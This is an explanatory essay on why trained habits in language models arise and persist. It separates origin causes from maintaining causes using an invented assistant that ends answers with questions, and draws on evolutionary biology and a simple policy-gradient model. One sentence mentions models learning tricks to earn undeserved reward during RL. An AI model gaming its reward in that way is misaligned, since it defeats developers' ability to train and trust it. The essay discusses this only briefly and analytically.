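# Why a trained AI behaviour arose and why it persists

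## Two questions about a trained behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats until the output is complete. Developers train the model to produce these probabilities rather than writing them by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, in many small steps. Training leaves a model with habits, such as a usual length of answer, a stock phrase or a set way of declining a request. Why a habit arose and why it persists are separate questions. Biologists keep these questions apart for the traits of organisms, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) have reworded the biologists' questions for AI.

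In an invented example, a developer wants a chat assistant to keep conversations going. At first, 5% of its answers end with a question to the user. For a month, the developer adds a bonus to the training score of each answer that ends this way, and the share rises to 80%. Users find the questions tiresome, so the developer removes the bonus and spends a second month training the model on arithmetic, programming and safety. At the end of that month, 78% of answers still end with a question.

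The bonus produced the habit, since without it the share would presumably have stayed near 5. But there was no bonus in the second month, so a bonus cannot have kept the share near 80 then. Something else in that month's training may have favoured closing questions, or nothing in it may have affected them either way. The figures fit both explanations, and a developer who wants to get rid of the questions needs to know which is true.

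### The stages of training

Training starts from random parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on large collections of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that may follow one quiz question with another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text. Some tendency to end on a question can therefore exist before any developer rewards it.

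All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, which can be written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate the responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT data for these models include machine-generated examples with long passages of written-out reasoning.

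Developers collect preference data because many qualities of an answer are easier to compare than to demonstrate. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and people or another model mark the better ones. Developers can then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

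Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rollouts, the outputs or sequences of actions that it generates during training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes two workloads, a generator that produces the rollouts and a trainer that updates the model on them. The update raises the probability of rollouts that scored well. The score can come from a reward model or, if the result can be checked, from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the code.

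When the score comes from a reward model, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The quantity that training tries to maximise is then

average reward − β × KL(model, reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The reference is commonly the model as it stood before this stage.

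RL can reward only what the model produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among patterns of computation inside a model, suggests that many current models probably finish RL without certain tricks for earning undeserved reward because they never happened to try them during training. In the invented case, the bonus could reinforce ending with a question because 5 answers in 100 already did so. If none had, the same bonus might have had no effect.

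In practice, developers vary this order and repeat parts of it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from DeepSeek, describes the standard paradigm as SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text, and training moves its token probabilities on that text towards those of one or more teacher models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers first trained specialist models in separate fields with fine-tuning and RL, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that developers of production systems rarely run the preference stages only once, and instead keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

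### Where a model's own outputs become training data

In pretraining and most SFT, the training text comes from outside the model. An important exception is rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which a model trains on its own answers that pass a check. In the version that *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes, the current model writes five candidate answers to each question. If at least one is correct, a correct answer picked at random becomes the target for the model to imitate; otherwise the question is dropped for that round. The model makes one training pass over the targets, and the cycle repeats for up to fifteen rounds. The check covers only correctness, so if the chosen answer happens to end with a question to the user, that question becomes part of the target.

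Preference data routinely include the model's own outputs. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to find security flaws in code, has the SFT model write eight candidate responses to each query and forms pairs from them, so that the data stay close to what the model already produces. For safety training, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) instructed the SFT model to refuse unsafe requests and used its refusals, rather than human-written ones, as the preferred answers. A model's outputs can also serve as the rejected answers. One comparison in *Beyond Reasoning* pairs each correct answer with the most frequent wrong answer among sixteen samples from the base model.

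A reward model learns from rankings of such outputs, so the range of answers the language model wrote limits what the reward model can learn. The two are more closely connected in *DeepSeek-V4*. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the same network writes and scores the answers, and RL trains it in both roles.

By the RL stage, every update uses the model's own rollouts. On-policy distillation uses them too, but the teachers supply the correction. The model's outputs can affect training even when no update uses their text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo 3 developers discarded RL prompts on which the model already succeeded too often to learn much, so its earlier performance determined which tasks remained.

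The common technical distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning is similar to this one but not identical. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where the text used for each update comes from. On-policy learning uses fresh rollouts from the current model, while off-policy learning uses anything else: human demonstrations, a teacher's answers, stored preference pairs, or old rollouts from earlier versions of the model. Stored pairs and old rollouts count as off-policy, but they may still carry the model's own habits back into its training. An explanation of why a habit persists depends on whether the habit helped shape the data, however long ago.

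### Defining the two causes

An origin cause is whatever first made a behaviour common in a model, whether a reward, a set of examples, or chance in sampling. The test for whether an event was an origin cause is to rerun training from a point before the event and prevent it from happening. If the behaviour no longer becomes common, the event was an origin cause.

A maintaining cause is a factor that keeps the behaviour common now. To test whether a factor is one, researchers can continue training two copies of the current model, one without the factor and one with it. If the behaviour declines only in the copy trained without the factor, the factor is a maintaining cause.

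Both tests measure an effect by subtracting one percentage from another. Let *p* be the percentage of answers, over a fixed set of prompts, that end with a question. At the end of the first month, *p* was 80 per cent with the bonus. Suppose a rerun without the bonus gives 5 per cent. The bonus then has an origin effect of 75 percentage points. Suppose also that the second month's training included sample dialogues, many of which end with a question. The developer trains two copies of the present model for another month, one with the dialogues and one without. If *p* finishes at 78 per cent in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second, the dialogues have a maintaining effect of 48 percentage points over that month. The bonus has no maintaining effect because it has already been withdrawn, so there is nothing to remove.

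The definitions need some care in use. A factor can maintain a behaviour without referring to it. Zhao and colleagues treat the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the tokens before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Training that changes the middle of an answer therefore also changes which endings are likely. A reward for brevity might reduce closing questions even though no one designed it to, and a reward for a conversational tone might sustain them.

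The cause must also lie in the model's training or use, outside its parameters. Something in the parameters always carries a habit, and disabling the responsible circuit would end it, but that concerns the habit's mechanism, which He and colleagues list as a separate question. *The behavioral selection model* defines influence counterfactually at this inner level, as the degree to which a pattern of computation is responsible for the model's actions. Knowing which circuit produces the closing question does not settle whether anything in current training preserves that circuit.

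If developers stop training a model and leave its parameters fixed, its trained habits persist without anything to maintain them. But if the closing questions come from an instruction that accompanies every prompt, deleting that instruction can stop them immediately, without any training.

A behaviour can have more than one origin cause or maintaining cause. The quiz lists in the pretraining text and the later bonus may both have been necessary for the habit to spread, in which case both are origin causes. Maintaining causes can also be redundant. If two factors are each enough to keep the model asking questions, removing only one has no visible effect, so a developer who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The developer has to remove both at once to see their effect.

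### How the two causes combine

In the simplest situation, the same factor produced the behaviour and now maintains it. Suppose the bonus that encourages closing questions is still in force, while another part of the reward discourages them by favouring short answers. When the developer withdraws the bonus, the reward for brevity remains and the questions decline. Without some opposing pressure, withdrawing the bonus would leave the habit unchanged, so by the definition above the bonus would not have been a maintaining cause even while it was in force.

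Suppose the developer then removes the bonus and starts a new round of RL, with the question-asking model as the reference. The new reward favours short answers, which discourages the questions, but the KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference, which ends most of its answers with a question. If β is high enough, the habit survives. The bonus is its origin cause, while the KL penalty is what maintains it, so it is the maintaining cause. Lowering β, or using a reference from before the bonus, would let the questions fade.

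Human decisions can have the same effect as the penalty. *The behavioral selection model* points out that developers test their models before release, revise the training and test again, and that this process selects among behaviours in addition to the reward. If a team keeps picking the version that testers call engaging, it may be preserving the closing questions even after the bonus is gone from the training code.

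A habit can also have an origin cause but no maintaining cause. Suppose the second month of training consisted entirely of problems where a program checks the final number, and this training didn't change how the model ends ordinary conversations. The questions would then persist under little or no pressure from later training, which this report calls inertia. A search for a factor that sustains them would find nothing.

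The habit would not have spread in any of these situations without the original bonus. A developer therefore cannot learn which situation holds now from an experiment on the past, however well done.

### Why removing the origin cause may not be enough

The natural response to an unwanted habit is to find its source and delete that source. This keeps the habit from entering later models by the same route, if developers train them from an unaffected starting point. It fixes the existing model only if the source also helps maintain the habit. The same issue arises with a real habit that OpenAI has documented, its models' frequent mentions of goblins.

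If the habit has a maintaining cause, removing that cause can make the habit decline even when no one knows how it began. However, an origin cause that remains in place may bring the habit back in the next model. If the habit persists by inertia, there is no maintaining cause to remove, so the developer has to train against the habit, for instance by rewarding answers that simply stop, or return to a copy of the model from before the bonus and repeat the useful training that came after.

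A new model that never received the bonus can still learn to ask closing questions if developers train it with preference pairs, a reward model or selected answers from when an earlier model had the habit. Those materials are then an origin cause of the new model's habit, and deleting the bonus does not change them.

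## Origin and maintenance in biology, and how far they apply to training

It is a mistake to assume that a trait persists for the same reason it arose. Someone who deletes the source of an AI's habit and expects the habit to disappear makes this mistake. So does a biologist who finds out what a trait does for an animal today and concludes that the trait evolved to do it.

### Historical genesis and current use

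Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, traced the biologists' error partly to their colleagues' use of the word "adaptation" in two senses. The evolutionary biologist George Williams had defended the narrow sense, in which a feature is an adaptation only if natural selection shaped it for its current function. In Walter Bock's broad sense, an adaptation is any feature that helps its bearer survive and reproduce, however it arose.

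Darwin had already described a trait whose current use does not explain its origin. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the open seams between them, called sutures, make birth easier. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, though they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin inferred that sutures come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them during birth.

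Gould and Vrba proposed the word exaptation for a feature like this, one that helps its bearer now although selection did not build it for its current role. It may have been an adaptation for something else, or it may have had no use at all. They illustrate the idea with a common account of bird evolution, without judging whether it is true. In this account, feathers first kept a small dinosaur warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and those feathers later made flight possible. Selection also modified the feathers for each new use, and Gould and Vrba call these modifications secondary adaptations. The black heron of Africa also spreads its wings over shallow water and fishes in their shade, yet its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way.

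Gould and Vrba's most instructive example is the spotted hyena. The female's clitoris is as large as a penis, and her labia fuse into a false scrotum. Hans Kruuk observed that hyenas sniff one another's genitals when they meet after time apart. He could think of no other purpose for the female's organs, so he inferred that they had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested that the organs could instead be a by-product of high levels of androgens, the hormones that masculinise a body, and that hyenas later put them to social use. In mammals, high androgen levels enlarge the clitoris and fuse the labia whether or not these changes are useful. Such levels may also explain why female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominant over them.

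Hormone measurements published in 1979 fit this alternative. Male and female spotted hyenas had similar androgen levels. In the two related species tested, females had much lower levels than males and lacked both the dominance and the unusual organs. But Gould and Vrba concede that selection for conspicuous genitals could have raised the hormone levels, with size and dominance as by-products. More observations of the ceremony would not help decide between these histories, because both predict that hyenas use the organs in the ceremony today.

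Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred Bock's broad definition because experimenters can test what a feature does now, whereas the evidence about its origin is often lost. Gould and Vrba kept the broad category but renamed it "aptation", with adaptations and exaptations as its two kinds. They did not accept that biologists should stop asking a historical question because it is hard to answer. They also argued that a feature's later usefulness cannot explain why it exists now. They therefore rejected some biologists' claim that genomes contain many repeated stretches of DNA because evolution needs spare copies to work on, though such copies may well prove useful later. Similarly, a model's habit cannot have arisen because it would help in a later stage of training.

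### Origin functions and maintenance functions

Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, divide the question more finely. The F-word is "function". ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, had claimed that 80.4% of the genome consists of "functional elements", but it had largely detected biochemical activity. Such activity counts as a function in the most permissive sense of the word, which covers any effect a part has on the system that contains it. In that sense, if a piece of DNA raises the mutation rate, doing so is one of its functions, even if it harms the organism. Most biologists use a stricter sense, in which a function is an effect for which the part has been "under selection". Linquist and colleagues point out that this phrase covers two processes.

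Directional selection, also called positive selection, makes a variant more common because the variant improves fitness, the expected number of descendants. Over many rounds of mutation and selection, it can shape a complex organ. The biologist John Maynard Smith meant this when he wrote that the heart evolved because it pumped blood, since animals with better pumps left more descendants. A trait's origin function is an effect for which directional selection built the trait.

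Purifying selection preserves an existing trait by removing changes that make it work less well. An effect that purifying selection protects is a maintenance function.

Claims about origin and maintenance need different evidence. To show a maintenance function, an experimenter can disable the element and see whether the organism suffers. Biologists also compare species. If a DNA sequence has hardly changed in lineages that separated long ago, selection has probably been removing changes to it. Neither kind of evidence shows how the element arose. Linquist and colleagues write that origin functions "can only be inferred", and the inference requires reconstructing conditions that may no longer exist.

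The reverse inference fails too, because selection may have built a trait and then stopped maintaining it, leaving a relic. The paper's example is the appendix. A trait can have both kinds of function, as the heart presumably does, or only one, or neither. When it has both, the two need not be the same. Zebra mussels are robust enough to survive in ships' ballast, which now helps them invade new waters, but nobody thinks that robustness evolved for travel by ship.

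Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, show why a snapshot of the present cannot tell the two kinds of selection apart. Take a gene with two versions, A1 and A2, where carriers of A1 leave slightly more offspring. If *p* is the share of A1 in the population and *s* its relative advantage, the standard equation for the share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

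With *p* at 99% and *s* at 1%, the share rises to 99.01%. Biologists call this positive selection for A1 if A1 is a recent mutation on its way to becoming universal, and purifying selection against A2 if A1 had long been universal and A2 is a recent harmful mutation. The equation and the numbers are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in which version appeared first, which can't be read from *p* or *s*.

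Comparing many species does not remove the difficulty. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* (1994) describes three reasons two traits could regularly occur together across species. Selection may have favoured both traits. It may have favoured only one, with the other carried along because the same genes affect both (pleiotropy). Or a shared environment may have produced the pattern without any genetic connection. The paper concludes that researchers can separate these mechanisms only by measuring selection or genetic variation directly in many of the species.

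### Constructive neutral evolution

A trait can acquire a maintenance function without having had an origin function. The best-understood route is constructive neutral evolution, in which parts of a system come to depend on each other although the dependence never improved anything. Linquist and colleagues illustrate it with the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. Some of its genes contain introns, stretches that the cell copies into RNA with the rest of the gene and has to splice (cut) out before the RNA can function.

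1. One such intron originally folds into a shape that allows it to cut itself out, without help from any protein. It still does so in some strains of the mould.
2. In other strains, a protein happens to stick to the intron's RNA and stabilise it. The protein has an unrelated job in the cell, and since the intron already works, the binding brings no benefit.
3. Mutations occur that weaken the intron's own structure. Without the protein, they would stop the splicing, and selection would remove them. With the protein attached, the intron still splices, so the mutations do no harm. Some then spread through the population by genetic drift, that is, by chance differences in who leaves offspring.
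4. The intron can no longer cut itself out alone. From now on, any mutation that stops the protein from binding is harmful, and purifying selection removes it.

The mould splices this intron no better than it did at the beginning, but it now needs the protein to do so. This dependence is hard to undo, because several different mutations could have weakened the intron, and all those that spread would have to be reversed before the mould could do without the protein. As long as the protein is there, selection does not favour any of these reversals.

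Brunet and colleagues describe a version with two proteins, A and B, that bind and stabilise each other. Each then accumulates mutations that would be harmful without its partner. Deleting either one alone now harms the organism, but deleting both might make no difference or even help slightly, because the organism would no longer use resources to make them. An experimenter who deletes one gene at a time would find that each is needed, and might wrongly conclude that the pair evolved because it was useful. Redundant causes, described in the previous section, mislead in the opposite way, because removing them one at a time makes them look unimportant.

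It is unclear how common constructive neutral evolution is. The mould is a strong case because strains with and without the dependence both survive and can be compared. Proponents also suspect that it produced much of the spliceosome, a large assembly that removes introns in animals, plants and fungi. The spliceosome needs scores of proteins for a task that its RNA ancestor probably did alone, and it has no evident advantage in speed or accuracy. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that testing this explanation against every adaptive alternative would be an enormous job.

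### Whether maintenance is enough for a function

Experiments usually reveal what maintains a trait and not how it originated, which is one reason to define function by maintenance alone. The philosophers Brzović and Šustar proposed such a definition for genomics in 2020. They count an effect as a function if it contributes to the organism's fitness and did so for its ancestors, whether or not selection ever favoured the trait's spread. Brunet and colleagues object on two grounds.

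One objection to a definition that requires only maintenance goes back to the theologian William Paley, who in 1802 took the fit between organisms and their surroundings as evidence of a designer. Even if a designer had made eyes, blind animals would leave fewer offspring, so purifying selection would preserve eyes exactly as it does now. Such a definition therefore does not address how complex organs came to exist, which Brunet and colleagues, following Maynard Smith, regard as the main thing a theory of evolution has to explain.

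The other objection is that the definition is too broad, because it includes every part whose loss would now do harm, even parts that became necessary by accident. Saying that such a part "increases fitness" doesn't specify what the organism is being compared with. An organism with a given spliceosome protein is fitter than a mutant that has lost it, but it may be no fitter than a distant ancestor that never needed the protein.

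Brunet and colleagues accept maintenance as a legitimate subject. They agree that medical research can often ignore a trait's history, and they endorse the distinction that Linquist and colleagues draw; Doolittle is an author of both papers. But they object to using a single word for both ideas, and one of their cases shows how this can hide differences in history. An ancestor of Old World monkeys and apes had a spare copy of a gene, now called EDN, whose protein became much better at breaking down viral RNA. The improvement required changes to two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers worked out the ancestral protein and tested the changes in both orders. The first change reduced activity by 46% in one order and 21% in the other. Selection for antiviral activity could therefore have spread only the second change, and the first presumably spread by chance. Both are necessary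 today, and testing the modern protein would not reveal their different histories.

Paley argued that eyes must have had a designer. Design is a more serious possibility for the behaviour of AI models, because people do design their training. Finding that current training protects a behaviour does not tell developers whether someone once rewarded it on purpose or it began as a side effect. Describing a behaviour's causes avoids the dispute over the word "function", because a cause need not be a purpose.

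### Traits that help to maintain themselves

Unlike in the cases so far, a trait sometimes helps create the selection that maintains it. The classic example is runaway sexual selection, which the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher described in the early twentieth century.

Suppose males with slightly longer tails once survived a little better. Females that preferred them had healthier offspring, so the preference spread. As it became common, long-tailed males began to attract more mates, whether or not their tails helped them survive. Females with the preference then had a further advantage, because their sons tended to have long tails and attract more mates too. Each trait therefore helped the other spread. Tails could then grow well past the best length for survival, until the harm to survival cancelled the advantage in mating.

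A preference can spread in this way even if choosy females have no more offspring than others. For example, in an invented bird population, half the birds carry a gene for long tails, and 40% carry a gene for preferring long tails. At the start, having one gene makes a bird no more likely to have the other. Only males grow the tails and only females act on the preference, but both sexes pass on both genes. Each chick gets each gene from one parent at random. Every female mates once. Choosy females accept only long-tailed males, and the rest mate at random.

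Of 100 matings, long-tailed males get the 40 with choosy females and half of the other 60, which makes 70. In the next generation, 60% of the birds carry the tail gene. The preference gene is still at 40%, but because choosy mothers always had long-tailed mates, it is now more common among birds with the tail gene (45%) than among the others (32.5%). Long-tailed males now get 76 of every 100 matings, and since they are more likely than other males to carry the preference gene, that gene rises to 41% in the following generation. Being choosy gave no female more offspring. The preference gene spread because it had become associated with the tail gene, which gave males more matings.

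Runaway sexual selection can continue after its original cause disappears. If long tails stop helping survival, the preference for them still maintains them, and they still select for the preference. We can answer what would happen to tails if females stopped choosing, but there is no good answer to whether the preference or the tails are the real cause.

Loops like this have been central to a dispute about causation in biology. In 1961, Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, such as the physiology that produces a behaviour, from ultimate causes, such as the natural selection that explains why animals have it. He held that they answer different questions and do not compete. *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011), by Kevin Laland and colleagues, argues that this distinction may now hamper progress, and connects it to disagreements about development, cooperation and the evolution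 of language. *More on how and why* (2012), by Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, grants that the distinction still has explanatory value but objects that it led many biologists to regard an organism's development as irrelevant to its evolution.

Their alternative is reciprocal causation, which *More on how and why* describes as causation that cycles through biological systems. Besides sexual selection, the idea covers niche construction, the changes that organisms make to their own surroundings. A beaver's dam creates the pond in which selection then acts on beavers. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, from the website Niche Construction, concludes that natural selection need not be the first cause of an evolutionary episode. In the bird example, a female's choice of mate is a proximate process, involving nerves and hormones, that is also the source of selection on the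 male's tail.

*Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction* (2013), a critical reply, argues that Laland and colleagues rely on Mayr's distinction even as they attack it, and that standard theory had already accounted for the phenomena they cite. Runaway selection supports the second point, since the example above needed only ordinary inheritance and counting. The loop can also be described as a chain of events over time. This year's preference affects next year's tails, which affect the preference of the year after, and one can ask what would have followed without each event. Laland and colleagues are still right to warn against treating selection as an outside force that traits do not influence. The same warning applies to training when a model's own outputs help determine its later data or rewards.

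### Tinbergen's four questions

Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, proposed a related and better-known scheme in 1963. He distinguished four questions about any behaviour: which mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved. The answers complement one another, so a full account of a bird's song includes both what the bird learned and how its species came to sing.

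*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies the four questions to machines. Mechanism covers the algorithm and the conditions that trigger a behaviour. Development covers how a machine acquires the behaviour, whether from engineers' design choices, training data or its own experience. Function covers what the behaviour does for the people and institutions that use the machine, and therefore why some machines become common. Evolution covers how past designs influence later ones. For example, early decisions about microprocessors still constrain computing.

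The scheme divides the subject differently. If a reward made a chat model end its answers with questions, that belongs under development when following a single model, and under evolution if the habit passes through a series of models. The scheme has no separate heading for what keeps the habit going during one model's later training. Function comes closest, but Rahwan and colleagues use it mainly for success among users and developers. Tinbergen's questions are most useful for separating a behaviour's mechanism from its history. Work by He and colleagues introduces them briefly as a complement to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. *Position* (2026) cites them in arguing that complex systems, including machines, cannot be fully understood without studying their behaviour directly.

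### Translating the concepts to training

The comparison between training and evolution has a mathematical basis, at least for very simple learners. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a learner that attaches a weight to each possible response and picks responses in proportion to their weights. A successful response gains weight. If we treat the weights as numbers of individuals, learning looks like reproduction. Suppose ending on a question has a weight of 5 and ending without one has a weight of 95. If one success adds 1 to the weight of ending on a question, the probability of doing so rises from 5/100 to 6/101, or about 5.9%. In a population of 100 animals, 5 of which have a certain trait, one additional offspring with that trait changes the trait's share by the same amount.

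The table sets the main concepts beside their nearest counterparts in training, using the invented assistant from the previous section.

| Biology | Training | The closing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Sampling, which produces different rollouts from one prompt | 5 answers in 100 end with a question before any bonus |
| Directional selection | Training that makes a behaviour more common | The bonus raises the share from 5% to 80% |
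| Purifying selection | Training that counteracts departures from an existing behaviour | Sample dialogues hold the share at 78%, against 30% without them |
| Genetic drift | Chance in which rollouts and examples the updates use | Several high-scoring answers happen to end with questions |
| Relic | A behaviour that training once favoured and now neither favours nor opposes | The questions survive a month of unrelated arithmetic |
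| Exaptation | A behaviour that arose for one reason and that training now favours for another | A new reward for completed tasks favours the questions because they draw out missing details |

The exaptation in the last row requires training to respond to the new use. Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products that people put to new uses. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer seems to have left the basic formula much as it was, so on Grzankowski and colleagues' account it is still a water displacer. Similarly, users may come to find the assistant's closing questions handy, but this helps maintain the habit only if later updates, or developers choosing between versions,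 respond to what users find useful.

Constructive neutral evolution may also have a counterpart in training. A model trained by RL on arithmetic problems, where a program checks the final answer, might happen to copy the numbers from the problem onto a new line before it calculates. At first the copying makes no difference, because the model can read the numbers equally well from the prompt. But while the copy is always there, updates can weaken the model's ability to use the original numbers, and its score won't drop. Eventually the model fails if someone deletes the copied line. The reward for correct answers then maintains the copying, even though it never made the model more accurate than it was at the start.

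Developers can test saved versions from earlier in training to check whether the model learned to copy because copying helped. If deleting the line was harmless in an early version, a gain in accuracy did not produce the habit. A developer who tested only the finished model would see accuracy fall without the line and could easily conclude that such a gain had produced it. Biologists can rarely test earlier forms, because the ancestors they would need are usually extinct.

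### Where the analogy breaks down

The simple learner has a separate weight for every response, but a language model produces all its answers from the same parameters. An update that makes one answer more likely can therefore change answers to prompts that were not used in the update. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is a milder form of this. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* reports that fruit flies bred for fertility late in life also lived longer, flew for longer and resisted starvation better. Shared parameters connect a model's behaviours far more widely, so a habit may have spread because training rewarded something else.

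A population keeps old variants for a while because some individuals still carry them. A model has only one current set of parameters, so if an update overwrites a behaviour, the behaviour is preserved only if developers have saved an earlier version of the model.

Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas gradient-based training calculates which small change to the parameters would most improve the training objective and moves them in that direction. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples from outside the model, so it can teach a behaviour that the model practically never showed, while natural selection can favour only variants that already exist. The nearest biological parallel is the capture of a gene from another organism. Brunet and colleagues describe how several mammalian lineages acquired viral genes that fuse cells together and suppress immune responses, and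 that now help to form the placenta. RL is closer to ordinary selection, because it reinforces only what the model has produced.

Gradient updates are directed, but the algorithm calculates each one from the current parameters, without foresight. If a behaviour needs two changes that each lower the score on their own, as with the amino acids in EDN, gradient training may have as much trouble reaching it as selection does. Directed updates do make strict neutrality less likely, however. One update can adjust most of a model's parameters, so many updates may each slightly strengthen or weaken a habit that isn't directly rewarded or penalised. Calling such a habit a product of drift would require evidence that these effects cancel out.

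For explaining persistence, the most important difference is that selection and mutation can both stop in training. In a living lineage, mutations keep occurring and gradually change any sequence that selection does not protect, so biologists treat a conserved sequence as evidence of purifying selection. Suppose each unprotected position in a piece of DNA has an even chance of staying the same over some long period. If ten such positions change independently, the probability that all ten stay the same is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a biologist finds ten positions unchanged, protection by selection is a much better explanation than chance.

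Once developers stop updating a model, by contrast, the survival of a habit is no evidence that training ever protected it. Even while training continues, it may hardly affect the parameters behind a particular habit. How strongly survival suggests protection therefore depends on how much later training disturbs the habits it does not target. If 95% of unprotected habits survive a month of arithmetic training, the survival of one more is almost no evidence that something is maintaining it, whereas it would be strong evidence if only 5% survived.

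## Behaviours that persist because later training barely acts on them

A very simple model is enough to calculate how strongly later training acts on a habit. Suppose that a single number θ controls how often the invented chat assistant ends an answer with a question, through the probability

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Half of the answers end with a question at θ = 0, and 80% do at θ = 1.39. The odds of a question, p/(1 − p), equal e^θ and are 4 to 1 at 80%.

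If answers that end with a question earn r₁ on average and the others earn r₀, the average reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀. Policy-gradient methods, the usual RL algorithms for language models, move θ in the direction that raises this average. The expected change is proportional to the slope:

expected change in θ ∝ p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

While the bonus applies, r₁ is larger than r₀ and training increases *p*. Once the developer withdraws the bonus, the two rewards are equal, so the expected change in *p* is zero, whatever its value. Withdrawing a reward therefore does not by itself extinguish the behaviour it reinforced.

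Individual updates can still move θ. Suppose every answer now earns a reward of 1. If the model adds a closing question 80% of the time, each answer with one raises θ by 0.2 units and each answer without one lowers it by 0.8. Answers with a closing question are four times as common, so the movements cancel on average. θ still wanders somewhat at random, which can matter when a model trains on its own outputs for a long time. If developers subtract the average reward first, as they often do, each of these updates is zero.

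*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula for a learner with a separate parameter for each action in each situation. Apart from a constant, the slope is

(how often the situation occurs) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action),

where the advantage is how much more the action earns than the learner's average in that situation. The closing question has an advantage of (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), which gives the simpler formula above. A habit escapes pressure if it has no advantage or disadvantage, as after the withdrawal of the bonus. It also escapes if its situation never comes up, as in a month of arithmetic problems without ordinary conversations, although in a language model the shared parameters make this escape incomplete. And it nearly escapes if the alternatives have become so improbable that the learner hardly ever tries them.

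### Extinction in animals

Animals respond differently to the loss of a reward. In instrumental conditioning, an experimenter rewards an action, such as pressing a lever, until the animal performs it often. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes how the behaviour gradually disappears once the rewards stop, a process psychologists call extinction.

Part of the contrast may lie in what the learner stores. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of how a signal such as a tone comes to predict food, the animal holds a prediction and corrects it after each trial. If every correction closes a tenth of the gap between prediction and outcome, a prediction of 0.8 falls to 0.28 after ten tones without food, and the response weakens with it. A policy gradient instead compares the rewards of the available actions, and if none of them is rewarded any more,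 there is no difference to learn from. Pressing a lever also takes effort, which gives an animal a small reason to stop when no more food comes. A reward for short answers would discourage the closing questions in a similar way.

The Rescorla–Wagner model also implies that extinction erases what the animal learned. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong. The response can return after a pause alone, after the animal receives food without the tone, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. Rewarded actions can return too. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes resurgence, in which an extinguished action reappears because a newer alternative is no longer rewarded. If the original reward resumes, animals usually relearn the action much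 faster than they first learned it.

An animal can therefore stop showing a behaviour but keep a hidden capacity for it. Models can too, so how often a model shows a habit and how easily the habit would return need to be measured separately.

### Penalties that pull a habit back

Training can include a force that does extinguish an unrewarded habit. One is the KL penalty, if its reference is a model from before the bonus. In the one-parameter model, adding the penalty changes the formula to

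expected change in θ ∝ p(1 − p)[(r₁ − r₀) − β(θ − θ_ref)],

where θ_ref is the reference model's value. The reference asks a closing question in 5% of answers, so θ_ref is −2.94, which is 4.33 below the value for 80%. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.433 exactly balances the penalty at 80%. When the developer removes the bonus, the penalty acts like an opposing reward of 0.433, which weakens as the habit declines towards 5%.

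Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an equivalent formula for where such training ends up. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = reference odds × e^((r₁ − r₀)/β).

Here the bonus multiplies odds of 1 to 19 by 76, giving odds of 4 to 1. Without the bonus, the multiplier is 1, so the odds return to the reference model's 1 to 19. But if the developer has since made the question-asking model the new reference, the same penalty preserves the habit.

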